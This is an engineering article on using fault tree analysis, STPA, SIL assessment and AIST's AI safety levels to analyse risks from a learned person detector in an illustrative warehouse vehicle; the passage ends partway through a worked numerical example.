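# Using fault trees, STAMP/STPA and SIL assessment to analyse the risks of machine learning in safety-related systems

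## What is quality in use, and how can a machine learning component degrade it?

A machine learning component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers collect examples, and a training program fits a model to them. The model then turns new inputs into outputs, such as a camera picture into the positions of the people in it. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, has spread to medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving vehicles, avionics and mobile robots. A wrong output in any of these fields can lead to injury.

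Safety engineers developed fault tree analysis (FTA), System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and the assessment of safety integrity levels (SIL) to analyse dangerous machines before learned components became common in them. Analysts can reuse these methods to find and rank the ways a machine learning component makes a system less safe, and to derive requirements on its data, tests and monitoring.

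Such an analysis has to protect the system's quality in use, which is the quality that the whole system delivers to its end users in its real setting. The term comes from software standards, and it is the top level of the quality scheme in the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). Developers follow the guideline voluntarily. Its third edition appeared in English in January 2023. A fourth, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), followed in Japanese that December, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) has an appendix on it.

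### A warehouse vehicle and the terms of safety engineering

An invented example is a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. Its controller sets the speed and applies the brakes. The controller relies on a camera with a learned person detector, which should detect people far enough ahead for the vehicle to slow down in time. The vehicle also has a laser scanner that uses no machine learning. The scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front and can stop the vehicle on its own. A human supervisor watches from a desk and can override a stop, for example when a loose sheet of plastic film has halted the vehicle.

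This is a safety-related system because its malfunction or failure to act can lead to harm. The National Academies use "harm" to mean injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that, combined with certain conditions in the environment, leads to harm. In this example, the hazard is that the vehicle is driving towards a person and has too little room left to stop. The person may still step aside and avoid injury, so a hazard does not always result in harm.

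Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent accident of moderate severity can be compared on the same scale. No system has zero risk. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that context. They stress that setting this level requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

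A safety function brings the system into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. The stop that the laser scanner triggers is an example. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working when needed. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety function must be, of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

### The three layers of quality

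AIST places quality in use at the top of three layers. The middle layer, external quality, is what the system requires of a component inside it. The bottom layer, internal quality, covers the properties developers can measure or check in the component while they build it.

The guideline gives the example of a module that recognises objects in images from a car's front camera. One quality in use of the car is safety, meaning that it avoids collisions with obstacles in every environmental condition in which people can drive it. The module therefore needs the external quality of recognising objects correctly in all weathers and at all times of day. This depends on an internal quality, how completely the training data covers these conditions, which developers establish when they prepare the data. In a second example, an automated share-trading service, the quality in use is profit, and an external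 quality of the forecasting module is small errors in price prediction. AIST does not fix a list of qualities in use because they differ so much between applications, but freedom from harm matters most for a system that can hurt people.

In the warehouse, quality in use means above all that the vehicle injures nobody. The corresponding external quality is that the detector rarely misses a person, whatever the lighting, clothing or posture. Internal quality includes whether the training and test images show people crouching or standing half hidden behind a rack.

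Requirements are easier to pass down these layers than evidence is to pass up. AIST assumes that no numerical indicator captures external quality satisfactorily in general, and has developers establish it by assessing nine internal characteristics, including dataset coverage and the stability of the trained model. External quality is therefore inferred from these assessments. For example, good coverage of dim lighting in the data makes the detector more likely to find people in a dim aisle, but does not measure how often it does so.

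The link between the component and the system is even weaker. AIST considers it impractical to strictly guarantee that a machine learning system always operates safely, and observes that conventional software around the learned part often keeps real systems safe. The laser scanner has that role in the warehouse. If the detector misses a person, the scanner stops the vehicle and quality in use is maintained. But errors that endanger nobody directly can still degrade quality in use. If the detector reports a person wherever a jacket hangs on a rack, the false alarms halt the vehicle repeatedly, and a supervisor who has cleared many of them may one day clear a stop that protected somebody. An accuracy score for the detector would not distinguish errors that the system handles safely from those that lead to injury.

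### Quality in use in the ISO/IEC 25000 series

The ISO/IEC 25000 series of international standards on software quality, known as SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), contains an older and broader notion of quality in use. In *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) explain that the product quality model is used to evaluate a system during development, and the quality-in-use model to evaluate it at run time. Until 2023, both models were in one standard, ISO/IEC 25010:2011, which gave quality in use five characteristics: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage.

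The 2023 revision moved quality in use into its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019, and reduced its characteristics to three (ISO/IEC, 2023). arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary for software architects, lists them as beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Freedom from risk covers risks to human life and health, as well as economic, social and environmental risks. The revised ISO/IEC 25010 also added safety to the characteristics of product quality (ISO/IEC, 2023), so the models for quality in use and product quality now both address safety.

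Two features of the 2023 definition are useful for a safety analysis. First, it includes stakeholders whom the system's use affects, whereas AIST's definition of quality in use mentions only end users. A worker who crosses the vehicle's path on the way to lunch is affected but is not ordinarily an end user. AIST does include third parties in its definition of safety. Second, the 2023 definition presupposes a specified context of use, and anyone who changes the context has to specify it again. A claim that the vehicle has good quality in use therefore applies only to a particular warehouse, with its lighting, traffic and working habits.

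AIST's internal quality roughly matches the standards' internal measures of quality, but its external quality does not match their external measures, because those depend on a kind of number that AIST doubts one can generally obtain. AIST assumes no clear relationship between its breakdown of quality and the one in ISO/IEC 25010.

Separate documents adapt the series to AI. The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, published in June 2023, changed the definition of functional correctness because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*). The technical specification ISO/IEC 25058 (2024) added guidance on evaluation, which includes health and safety risk mitigation as a heading under freedom from risk. Both documents still use the older set of five characteristics. The draft second edition of 25059, published by the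 European standards committee CEN as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), follows the 2023 revision. Its ballot closed in March 2026, and CEN lists publication for July 2027. Until then, a team that cites "quality in use" for an AI system should state which edition it means.

Kuwajima and Ishikawa found that many SQuaRE measures are hard to apply to machine learning in practice because they are fractions, such as the number of missing functions divided by the number of functions in the specification. These measures suit a conventional program, which has separate functions to count, but a pedestrian detector has one large, loosely defined function, finding pedestrians. Its overall accuracy on a dataset doesn't show where it fails. They propose that domain experts partition the data, for example by type of pedestrian and by weather, and that evaluators judge the component on each partition separately.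 Even then, a detector can succeed on one picture and fail on a very similar one, so each result needs a statement of its uncertainty.

### How a component that works as trained can still cause harm

Much of functional safety concerns faults, such as a broken sensor, a short circuit or a programming error. But a learned detector can contribute to an injury even when nothing is faulty. Suppose nearly all the people in its training images stand upright in bright light, and it then fails to detect a worker crouching in a dim aisle. The camera and software are working correctly, and the model's behaviour follows from its training.

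ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, defines two terms for this. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a function's specification or performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the environment that turns this shortfall into unsafe behaviour. The National Academies present the standard as a complement to methods that focus on failures, because it deals with foreseeable misuse and with systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. The two terms also fit a warehouse vehicle well, although the standard does not cover it.

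A weakness in the detector and the conditions that expose it are each harmless alone. Poor detection of crouching people does no harm where nobody crouches in a driving lane, and dim light does no harm if the detector copes with it. Together they produce a wrong output, which becomes a hazard only if the rest of the system fails to catch it. For example, the laser scanner may also miss the worker because their outstretched arm lies below the plane it sweeps.

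The remedy also depends on whether the fault lies in the specification or in the performance. If the specification omits people crouching in the aisles, the analysis of the setting was incomplete, and more training on the existing categories will not help. If the specification includes them and the detector still misses them, the problem is in the data or the model. AIST gives a reason to expect incomplete specifications in machine learning projects. Programmers who write rules by hand must think through the environmental conditions as they code. Developers are drawn to machine learning partly because it spares them that work, so the analysis no longer happens unless somebody schedules it early in the design.

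The difficult cases are conditions that occur, but rarely. AIST contrasts snow in summer, which developers may exclude, with snow in spring around Tokyo, which the system has to cope with even though it may be missing from the collected data. Developers cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a missing condition is one they can exclude or one the system must handle.

### Three sources of deterioration

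A deterioration risk is a way that quality in use can fall below what people require. Quality may be too low from the first day of operation, or it may fall later because the model or something outside it changes.

A component may be released with weaknesses that testing failed to expose. For example, a model may overfit, meaning that it fits its training data too closely and does badly on other data. AIST warns that evaluation on the available validation and test data cannot show whether the component works as intended on data it has never received. It therefore treats correctness on the datasets and stability on inputs outside them as separate characteristics. Noise, whether natural or added by an attacker, can cause errors in a model that lacks stability. In the warehouse, a detector whose training pictures show only staff in reflective vests may miss a visitor in a dark coat on opening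 day.

A detector that was adequate at release can become inadequate when its environment changes. If the warehouse installs new lamps or rearranges its racks, or people start wearing winter clothing, the pictures can stop resembling those in the training data even though the model has not changed. AIST also counts changes in the equipment that feeds the component, which would include a replacement camera. Changes in human oversight matter too. AIST points out that the required quality can differ between an early phase in which people monitor the system and full operation in which they do not. If the supervisor gets more vehicles to watch, people's safety depends more on the same detector.

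Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that worked before. Retraining risks this because it adjusts the whole model, and developers cannot confine the effect to the cases they want to improve. AIST notes that a model trained on many risk-prone cases sometimes performs poorly on other cases. Suppose the developers retrain the warehouse detector so that it stops reporting hanging jackets as people. The false alarms disappear and the average score rises, but the detector now misses workers standing still beside a rack.

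An increase in near misses could come from any of these sources, and each requires different evidence. Developers can look for weaknesses before release by testing conditions that the datasets cover thinly. Environmental change shows up only in operation, so somebody has to monitor inputs and outcomes. To catch regression, developers compare the old and new versions on the same cases, one condition at a time, before the new version goes into the vehicle.

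The warehouse operator cannot yet tell from this which weaknesses deserve attention first. In a SIL assessment, analysts ask how dependable the function that protects people must be. With a fault tree, they start from one event, such as "the vehicle strikes a person", and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. With STPA, they ask how control of the vehicle could become unsafe, including cases in which the detector, the scanner and the supervisor each do what their designers or managers expected.

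## What does a SIL assessment give the analysis, and what can it not say about a learned component?

In a SIL assessment, analysts first estimate how often the machine and its ordinary control system would endanger people if no safety function intervened, and compare that risk with the tolerable risk. Safety functions and other measures must then reduce the risk to the tolerable level. In the warehouse, the ordinary control system consists of the camera, the learned detector and the controller. The laser scanner is protection, so the analysts leave it out of the first estimate. When the detector misses a person, they count the miss as a demand, meaning an occasion when a safety function has to act.

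### From hazards to a required risk reduction

The analysts first need a list of hazards. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on IEC 61508, describes workshops in which specialists combine properties of a process with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". This technique, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from processing plants but also works for control loops. In the vehicle's case, no braking and late braking both lead to the hazard of driving towards a person with too little room to stop. Too much braking leads to a different hazard, that the load slides off.

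The analysts then rate each hazard. Part 5 of IEC 61508, which offers example methods and is not mandatory, includes a decision diagram called a risk graph. Its branches follow the answers to four questions:

- Severity: how badly could the event injure people?
- Exposure: how much of the time are people in the danger zone?
- Avoidability: could a person notice the danger and get out of the way?
- Demand rate: how often would the event occur without the safety function?

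Each path through the graph leads to a SIL, to no special requirement, or to the conclusion that a single safety function is not enough. The organisation has to calibrate the graph to its own tolerable risk before using it.

A loaded vehicle in the warehouse could kill somebody, and people walk in its lanes throughout the shift. It moves slowly enough for an alert worker to step aside, but without a protective stop it would often drive towards somebody. Suppose these answers lead to SIL 2 on the operator's calibrated risk graph. This result and all the vehicle's numbers below are illustrative.

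Where analysts have frequencies, they can calculate the required risk reduction directly. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years, so the risk must fall by a factor of 2,000. One safety function could achieve this if it failed on fewer than one demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. A SIL 2 function that fails at most once in 100 demands could also be combined with another safety system that fails at most once in 20. The combined probability of failure is then at most one in 2,000, but only if the two systems fail independently.

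### The four bands

IEC 61508 uses two measures of dependability, depending on how often the safety function has to act. In low-demand operation, with less than one demand a year on average, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand. The measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour in high-demand operation, with one demand a year or more, and in continuous operation, where the safety function runs as part of normal operation.

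| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The measures differ because a function that is rarely needed can be broken for months, and a periodic test may reveal the fault before the next demand. When demands are frequent, the next one usually comes before the next test, so almost every undetected dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event.

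People cross the vehicle's path many times a day, so its protective stop is a high-demand function. At SIL 2 it must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. An operator who used the low-demand column by mistake would accept up to one failed stop in 100. If the vehicle met people ten times an hour, a stop could then fail every ten hours on average.

### Allocating the vehicle's protective stop

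Once the engineers know the required risk reduction, they decide which parts of the system will provide it. They can have the protective stop depend on the scanner alone. The chain from the scanner to the brakes must then meet SIL 2, and the detector does not count towards the risk reduction. The detector still slows the vehicle early, so the scanner rarely has to trigger the stop.

This allocation is sound only if the scanner can stop the vehicle from any speed the controller may set. Suppose the scanner's range is long enough at walking pace but too short at full speed, and the designers rely on the detector to slow the vehicle near people. If the detector misses somebody, the scanner reacts too late. The detector is therefore part of the safety function in that design, even if the documents don't classify it that way.

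The engineers could instead explicitly credit the detector with a share of the risk reduction. On paper, a scanner chain at SIL 1 and a detector credited with a tenfold risk reduction reach the same figure as a scanner chain at SIL 2. But the tenfold reduction requires the detector to find at least nine out of ten people in the situations where the scanner fails. Its average miss rate does not establish this, because both sensors may miss the same person, such as the worker crouching in the dim aisle.

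The calculation is also wrong if a scanner fault persists unnoticed, because the vehicle then relies on the detector alone in every later encounter. With ten encounters an hour and one miss in ten, the detector would miss somebody after about an hour on average. The engineers can therefore claim the tenfold reduction only if diagnostics find scanner faults and halt the vehicle almost at once.

In layers of protection analysis, a table-based method that process engineers use to allocate risk reduction, Lundteigen gives an ordinary control system a failure probability no lower than 0.1, because nobody can argue that it is more reliable than the weakest SIL 1 function. The control system does not count as protection against an event that it caused. By the same reasoning, the detector cannot count as protection when its own miss put the person in danger.

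### What a machine learning team can take over

A team that develops or retrains the detector should ask for the hazard analysis records and the safety requirements specification. The specification is mandatory and contains the safety functions and their SILs. Its owners must keep it up to date throughout the system's life. Five items from these documents are directly useful.

| Item | Use for the machine learning team |
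|---|---|
| Hazard list | The team traces each kind of detector error to a hazard. A harmful error that matches no entry reveals a gap in the list. |
| Severities | They rank the errors. Missing a person in a driving lane comes before reporting a hanging jacket as a person. |
| Assumed exposure | It guides the choice of situations for datasets and tests, and gives the operator a figure to check against real traffic. |
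| Allocation of functions | It shows whether the detector performs any part of a safety function, and how much risk reduction depends on it. |
| Independence assumptions | They tell the team which shared causes to test, such as dust, a common power supply or a posture that both sensors miss. |

Oiwa's *Quality Management for Machine Learning Systems* uses the SIL as the starting point for choosing an AI safety level (AISL) on AIST's seven-level scale, where four levels roughly correspond to SILs.

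A team should check whether the analysts finished the assessment before the vehicle had a learned detector, because some of their answers may then no longer hold. Avoidability, for example, may have become worse even though the scanner is unchanged. The operator may have raised the speed limit because the vehicle can now detect people, which leaves a worker less time to step aside. Workers who trust the detector may also stop looking out for the vehicle.

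### Why a SIL is not an accuracy score

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, which for the protective stop runs from the sensor through the logic to the brakes. The draft scope of the next edition, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, allows engineers to apply the standard to part of a function, but not to state a final SIL for that part. It also allows them to apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs a learned model, whatever the model is. A supplier can therefore offer a computer with a SIL certificate for running neural networks, but the certificate is not evidence that the network detects people.

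A detector's accuracy also can't be compared directly with the vehicle's SIL band, because developers usually count correct answers per image or per object, whereas the band concerns dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the detector were the only protection for people, met ten of them an hour and missed one in 1,000. It would miss someone every 100 hours on average. To stay below one dangerous failure per million hours, it would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million.

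Even a proven failure rate would not be enough for a SIL. Lundteigen explains that the calculated rates leave out some types of failure and depend on uncertain data and models. The standard therefore adds measures against systematic faults, which people introduce in specification, design or operation. A systematic fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design or the process removes it.

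Higher SILs require stricter measures. For example, documentation of every development step is mandatory at all four SILs, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 to high at SIL 4. For software, the standard highly recommends automated checking of error-prone language features from SIL 3. Other measures include inspections that compare the implementation with its specification, and traceability, which links each safety requirement to the design and tests that fulfil it. These measures depend on a written description of what the software should do.

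A learned detector has no such specification in the usual sense. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI (adopted unchanged by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), the specification is replaced by the choice of training data and the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. The data contain no individual statements that an engineer could trace to a particular behaviour. As the National Academies point out, developers cannot collect data for every possible combination of inputs, so a specification by data is always incomplete.

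An annex to TR 5469 reviews each software measure in IEC 61508-3. Many carry over to the conventional parts of an AI system. Coding standards, for example, apply to the libraries that run a network but hardly at all to the model. Requirements traceability becomes difficult when the safety goal is to detect every pedestrian on the road, because engineers would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. However, the annex mentions existing standards that break person detection into smaller software functions, such as returning a measurement within a stated tolerance. Engineers can specify and trace these functions whatever technology they use, but a correct distance measurement does not show that the detector recognises the person.

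In conventional software, engineers build and test a countermeasure for each risk separately. They cannot do this with a learned model, because retraining adjusts the whole model. Oiwa adds that training a model on data for a risky condition does not guarantee an effective countermeasure even for that condition.

### How much testing would support a failure rate?

If a detector has no adequate specification, its developers might try to prove its failure rate by running it. Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To support the claim that the rate is no higher than λ with 95% confidence, the developers need a run so long that a system with that rate would get through it without failure only 5% of the time:

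e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ

The upper limit of SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours, and at that rate T is about 3 million hours. One vehicle running around the clock would need about 342 years without a dangerous failure to reach that total, and a hundred vehicles would need about three and a half years. For the upper limit of SIL 3, these figures are ten times as large. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the SIL 2 claim requires about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

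The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Lundteigen warns that software or hardware upgrades can invalidate field experience. A retrained detector is a new model, so its developers cannot simply add the old model's hours to its record. New lamps or a different mix of people in the aisles can also break the assumption, even if the detector is unchanged.

Low-demand functions seem easier to test because engineers can stage demands instead of waiting for them. About 300 independent demands without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure on demand is at most 1%. Frames from one video of the same worker are not independent, so 300 of them count as far fewer than 300 demands. The staged demands must also resemble real ones, including rare postures and bad light, and choosing them requires the knowledge of the setting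 that was missing from the specification.

### The dispute over learned components in safety functions

Given these difficulties, some engineers would keep learned components out of safety functions altogether, while others would allow them under certain conditions.

Readers of IEC 61508 disagree about whether the 2010 edition, the latest published, forbids AI. Lundteigen states that it does not permit AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says that Part 3 is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and marks it as "not recommended" at higher levels. In the standard, "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but a developer may still use it with a justification. The entry, in the software architecture table, is headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns one use of AI and is weak ground for banning a learned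 person detector.

The case for exclusion is stronger when it rests on the properties the standard requires of safety software. Reviewers cannot read a trained network as they read code, and Lundteigen adds that safety functions must be simple enough for engineers to verify fully and must behave as specified at every demand. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German occupational safety body, similarly says that deep learning systems are too complex for anyone to describe in full. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications. The railway sector is also cautious. A planned amendment to its software standard, outlined in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would include examples of machine learning in areas that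 are not critical to safety.

Supporters of conditional admission can cite the programmable controllers that began to replace relays in the 1980s. Many safety engineers objected that software was opaque, hid its faults and was too easy to change, but Lundteigen recounts how industry found ways to use it safely from the 1990s onwards. This precedent gives only limited support, because those engineers could still write a specification and check the program against it. A better argument is that conventional sensors miss some hazards, so keeping the detector out of the protective stop does not help a worker whose arm lies below the scanner's plane.

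TR 5469 offers a scheme for deciding the conditions, based on the AI technology's role (its usage level) and how far engineers can show that the technology has the properties safety requires.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions in its function |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
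| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods for class III when the report appeared. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries under a neural network may be class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be class II or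 III. The scheme rules out learning during operation at every usage level except D.

A detector that shares responsibility for the protective stop is at level A1. If the scanner alone is responsible for the stop, the detector is normally at level C, because its misses change how often the scanner has to act. Its developers therefore still have some safety requirements to meet when it is excluded from the safety function. The detector is at level D only if nothing it does can affect the stop.

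TR 5469 is informative, so nobody can certify a detector against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC reports that it registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and closed the committee-draft vote on the examples part in April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this series. In BSI's draft scope, Part 1 of that edition applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope for Part 3, on software, also mentions class III. Because the two drafts differ, developers should wait for the final wording before relying on either. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 in June 2026, and IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1.

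For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It guides manufacturers in deriving safety requirements for AI components and in arguing that a component meets them. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must convert or withdraw within six years. It does not cover warehouse vehicles, but a team can borrow its methods.

The two sides disagree most about class II. A team that assigns its detector to this class claims that its additional methods make up for the missing specification, and TR 5469 leaves it to the team to show this for each application. The claim is most credible where little depends on the detector and another device limits the damage. For the warehouse vehicle, the existing evidence favours relying on the scanner to trigger the stop wherever it can detect the hazard. Where it cannot, the operator can keep people out of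 the aisle, lower the speed or add a conventional sensor before relying on the detector for any risk reduction.

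## How deep must the analysis go?

AIST makes the depth of the analysis depend on the harm that the system could do, so a cart that might bruise an ankle needs less analysis than a vehicle that can kill. The team sets the AI safety level (AISL) by estimating how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could prevent it. The AISL determines the requirements for problem domain analysis (step A-1), in which the team turns the system's risks into attributes of the input data, such as lighting or posture.

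Mistakes in this step tend to stay hidden. If the team overlooks dim aisles, nobody collects pictures of them for training or testing, and the detector still passes its tests. AIST warns that such an omission is likely to show up only in the final system test or in operation.

### From harm to an AI safety level

For harm to people, AIST combines severity with the possibility of avoiding the harm.

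| Expected harm | Nobody can intervene to avoid it | A person overseeing the system can avoid it | A person always has to check or operate manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous deaths of several people | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 |
| Death or injury of one person | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 | Apply IEC 61508 |
| Injury causing permanent disability | Apply IEC 61508 | AISL 2 | AISL 1 |
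| Serious injury | Apply IEC 61508 | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 |
| Minor injury | AISL 1 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| Minor injury that possible victims can easily avoid | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.2 | AISL 0.1 |
| No harm | AISL 0 | AISL 0 | AISL 0 |

The columns describe what operators and supervisors can do. Whether the victim can get out of the way matters only for minor injuries, which have a separate row for that case. The row for one person's death or injury overlaps with the rows below it, which also cover injuries to one person. The upper row can reasonably be read as covering death and the most serious injuries.

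For anything worse than a minor injury, the table gives an AISL directly only if a person can oversee, check or operate the system, and never for a death. For eight cells, the team instead uses IEC 61508 or the equivalent standard for its sector. The team then assigns safety functions to the parts of the system, and if the learned component receives SIL 1, 2, 3 or 4, its AISL is the same number. Strictly, a SIL belongs to a complete safety function, so the team translates the level that the allocation requires of the component as software. The team may also use IEC 61508 for the remaining cells.

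AISL 0.2, 0.1 and 0 divide the range below SIL 1. AIST added them because many IT services and smart devices can do only slight damage, and the industrial standards put all of these in one category without a SIL. Performance levels a to e in ISO 13849, a standard for the safety of machine controls, roughly correspond to AISL 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2 and 3.

The loaded warehouse vehicle can kill somebody, so the team has to apply IEC 61508. In the illustrative assessment, its protective stop needed SIL 2. If the detector is part of that stop and the allocation assigns it SIL 2, the detector is at AISL 2. If the scanner performs the stop alone, the detector has no SIL to translate into an AISL. AIST allows AISL 0 in a hazardous system only for a component that neither contributes to the required safety nor interferes with it. The detector's misses affect how often the scanner has to act, so AISL 0 is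 hard to defend. The team then has to choose between AISL 0.1 and AISL 0.2, and 0.2 is the more cautious choice for a vehicle that can kill.

AIST does not expect anyone to assign AISL 3 or 4 directly to a learned component. It tells developers who arrive at these levels to reconsider the overall system so that less risk depends on the component. Suppose a heavier vehicle needed a SIL 3 stop and its designers relied on the detector alone. They could add a scanner with enough range, for example. Collecting more training pictures would not solve the problem, because the fourth edition of the guideline still contains no criteria for justifying AISL 3 or 4 in a component.

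A second table covers economic harm. Considerable damage that nobody can avoid leads to AISL 2, and even a minor loss of profit leads to AISL 1, the same level as an unavoidable minor injury. If a team has no better method, AIST suggests listing all the harms and taking the highest level among them. A team that looks only at injuries may therefore set the level too low.

### The three levels of problem domain analysis

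AIST defines three levels of requirements for the A-1 step, Lv 1 to Lv 3, and each level includes the work required at the one below.

| AISL of the component | Level of A-1 | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lv 1 or above | Examine and record the major causes of possible quality loss, and reflect them in the data design |
| 0.2 | Lv 2 or above | Analyse the risks to quality in use across the whole system with a certain level of engineering coverage; decide which risks need measures; derive attributes from them and record the reasons |
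| 1 | Lv 3 | Also study earlier results, the team's own and other people's, and extract risks with an engineering analysis such as a fault tree |
| 2 to 4 | Lv 3 and more | AIST has yet to define the additional requirements |

At Lv 1, a short document may be enough. It might list dim light, crouching workers and a dirty lens as the main reasons people go undetected, and define lighting and posture as attributes of the data.

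Lv 2 covers the whole system, so the team must also examine the braking, the speed setting and the supervisor's overrides. For each risk, the team decides whether a measure is necessary. A dirty lens may need a cleaning routine, for example, and crouching workers need their own category in the data. The team also records which features of the environment make learning difficult, such as reflections on a polished floor. AIST does not prescribe a method for this level or say how much coverage is enough. A workshop with guidewords, like the HAZOP in a SIL assessment, could reasonably qualify.

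At Lv 3, the team also has to read earlier studies of similar environments and systems, and record what it adopted, what it rejected and why. It also has to use a more formal engineering analysis to identify the risks to the whole system and their causes. AIST names fault tree analysis as an example, so the wording allows another method, such as STPA.

The scale does not cover the most dangerous uses. A detector at AISL 2, which may be part of a SIL 2 safety function, has the same written A-1 requirements as a detector at AISL 1. The fourth edition, published in December 2023, still left the additional requirements to future work, so developers of an AISL 2 detector cannot treat Lv 3 as sufficient. For systems with strong functional safety needs, AIST gives priority to IEC 61508-1 or an equivalent standard and offers its own guideline as a supplement for the learned part.

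Other qualities can raise the level of A-1. If a contract obliges the supplier to reach a certain detection rate, AIST places the component at the strictest of its three levels for AI performance, which requires at least Lv 2. A component with an AISL of only 0.1 may therefore need the deeper analysis for commercial reasons.

The levels govern how systematically a team searches, but not how much detail it uses to describe the world. AIST observes that if a team analysed every small difference between situations, it could write an ordinary program from the results and would have no reason to use machine learning. The team has to decide which distinctions people will manage and which the model will learn. Warehouse lighting is a good candidate for people to manage because it can sharply reduce the detector's performance. The exact angle of a worker's arm is better left for the model to learn,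 provided the data contain enough variety.

### A worked case: the light cart

Suppose the warehouse also has a parcel cart that uses a camera with a learned person detector but has no laser scanner. The cart is too light and slow to do more than bruise an ankle. However, the aisles are narrow and the cart is quiet, so a worker facing a shelf cannot easily avoid it, and no supervisor could react in time. The harm is an unavoidable minor injury, which is AISL 1. By default, AIST requires the component to meet the same level as the system, so the detector is also at AISL 1 and its developers must work to Lv 3. This means they have to search earlier studies and carry out an analysis such as a fault tree.

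The required level drops if a person can prevent the injury. If an attendant walks beside the cart with a stop button during a trial, for example, the harm falls under human oversight, the level becomes AISL 0.2, and Lv 2 is enough. When the attendant leaves, the cart returns to AISL 1. AIST requires a team to change its quality targets at the same time as the mode of operation, so the Lv 3 analysis has to be ready before unattended operation begins. A remote supervisor justifies the lower level only if the team can show that the supervisor can notice a worker the system has failed to detect and stop the cart before it reaches them.

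AIST also allows the team to lower the level by one if other software monitors the learned component for undesirable outputs and corrects them, for example by overwriting them. The team must be able to judge, by conventional methods, that this other software is of sufficient quality.

Suppose the developers add a short hand-written program that compares successive pictures. If the detector reports a worker in one picture and an empty aisle a fraction of a second later, the program restores the worker's position and the cart keeps braking. Engineers can review and test this program in the usual way. The detector's level drops from AISL 1 to AISL 0.2, and A-1 drops from Lv 3 to Lv 2. The team must still analyse the risks to the whole system, but it is no longer specifically required to use a fault tree or study earlier results. The data requirements are also looser, including those for the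 combinations of conditions that the datasets must cover.

The reduction is available only when the team does not apply a functional safety standard. If the team applies IEC 61508, the allocation of safety functions already takes the other protective devices into account, so lowering the translated AISL for them would count the same protection twice.

### What the one-level reduction takes for granted

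AIST's condition concerns the quality of the correcting software, but even good software can fail to help if it depends on the same information as the detector. The comparison program can restore a worker who disappears from one picture by copying the worker's earlier position, but if the detector never found the worker, there is no earlier position to copy.

Illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the cart meets workers 10,000 times, of which 9,500 are in bright light and 500 in dim light. The detector misses 1% of the workers in bright light and 20% in dim light:

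- Bright light: 9,500 × 0.01 = 95 misses
- Dim light: 500 × 0.20 = 100 misses

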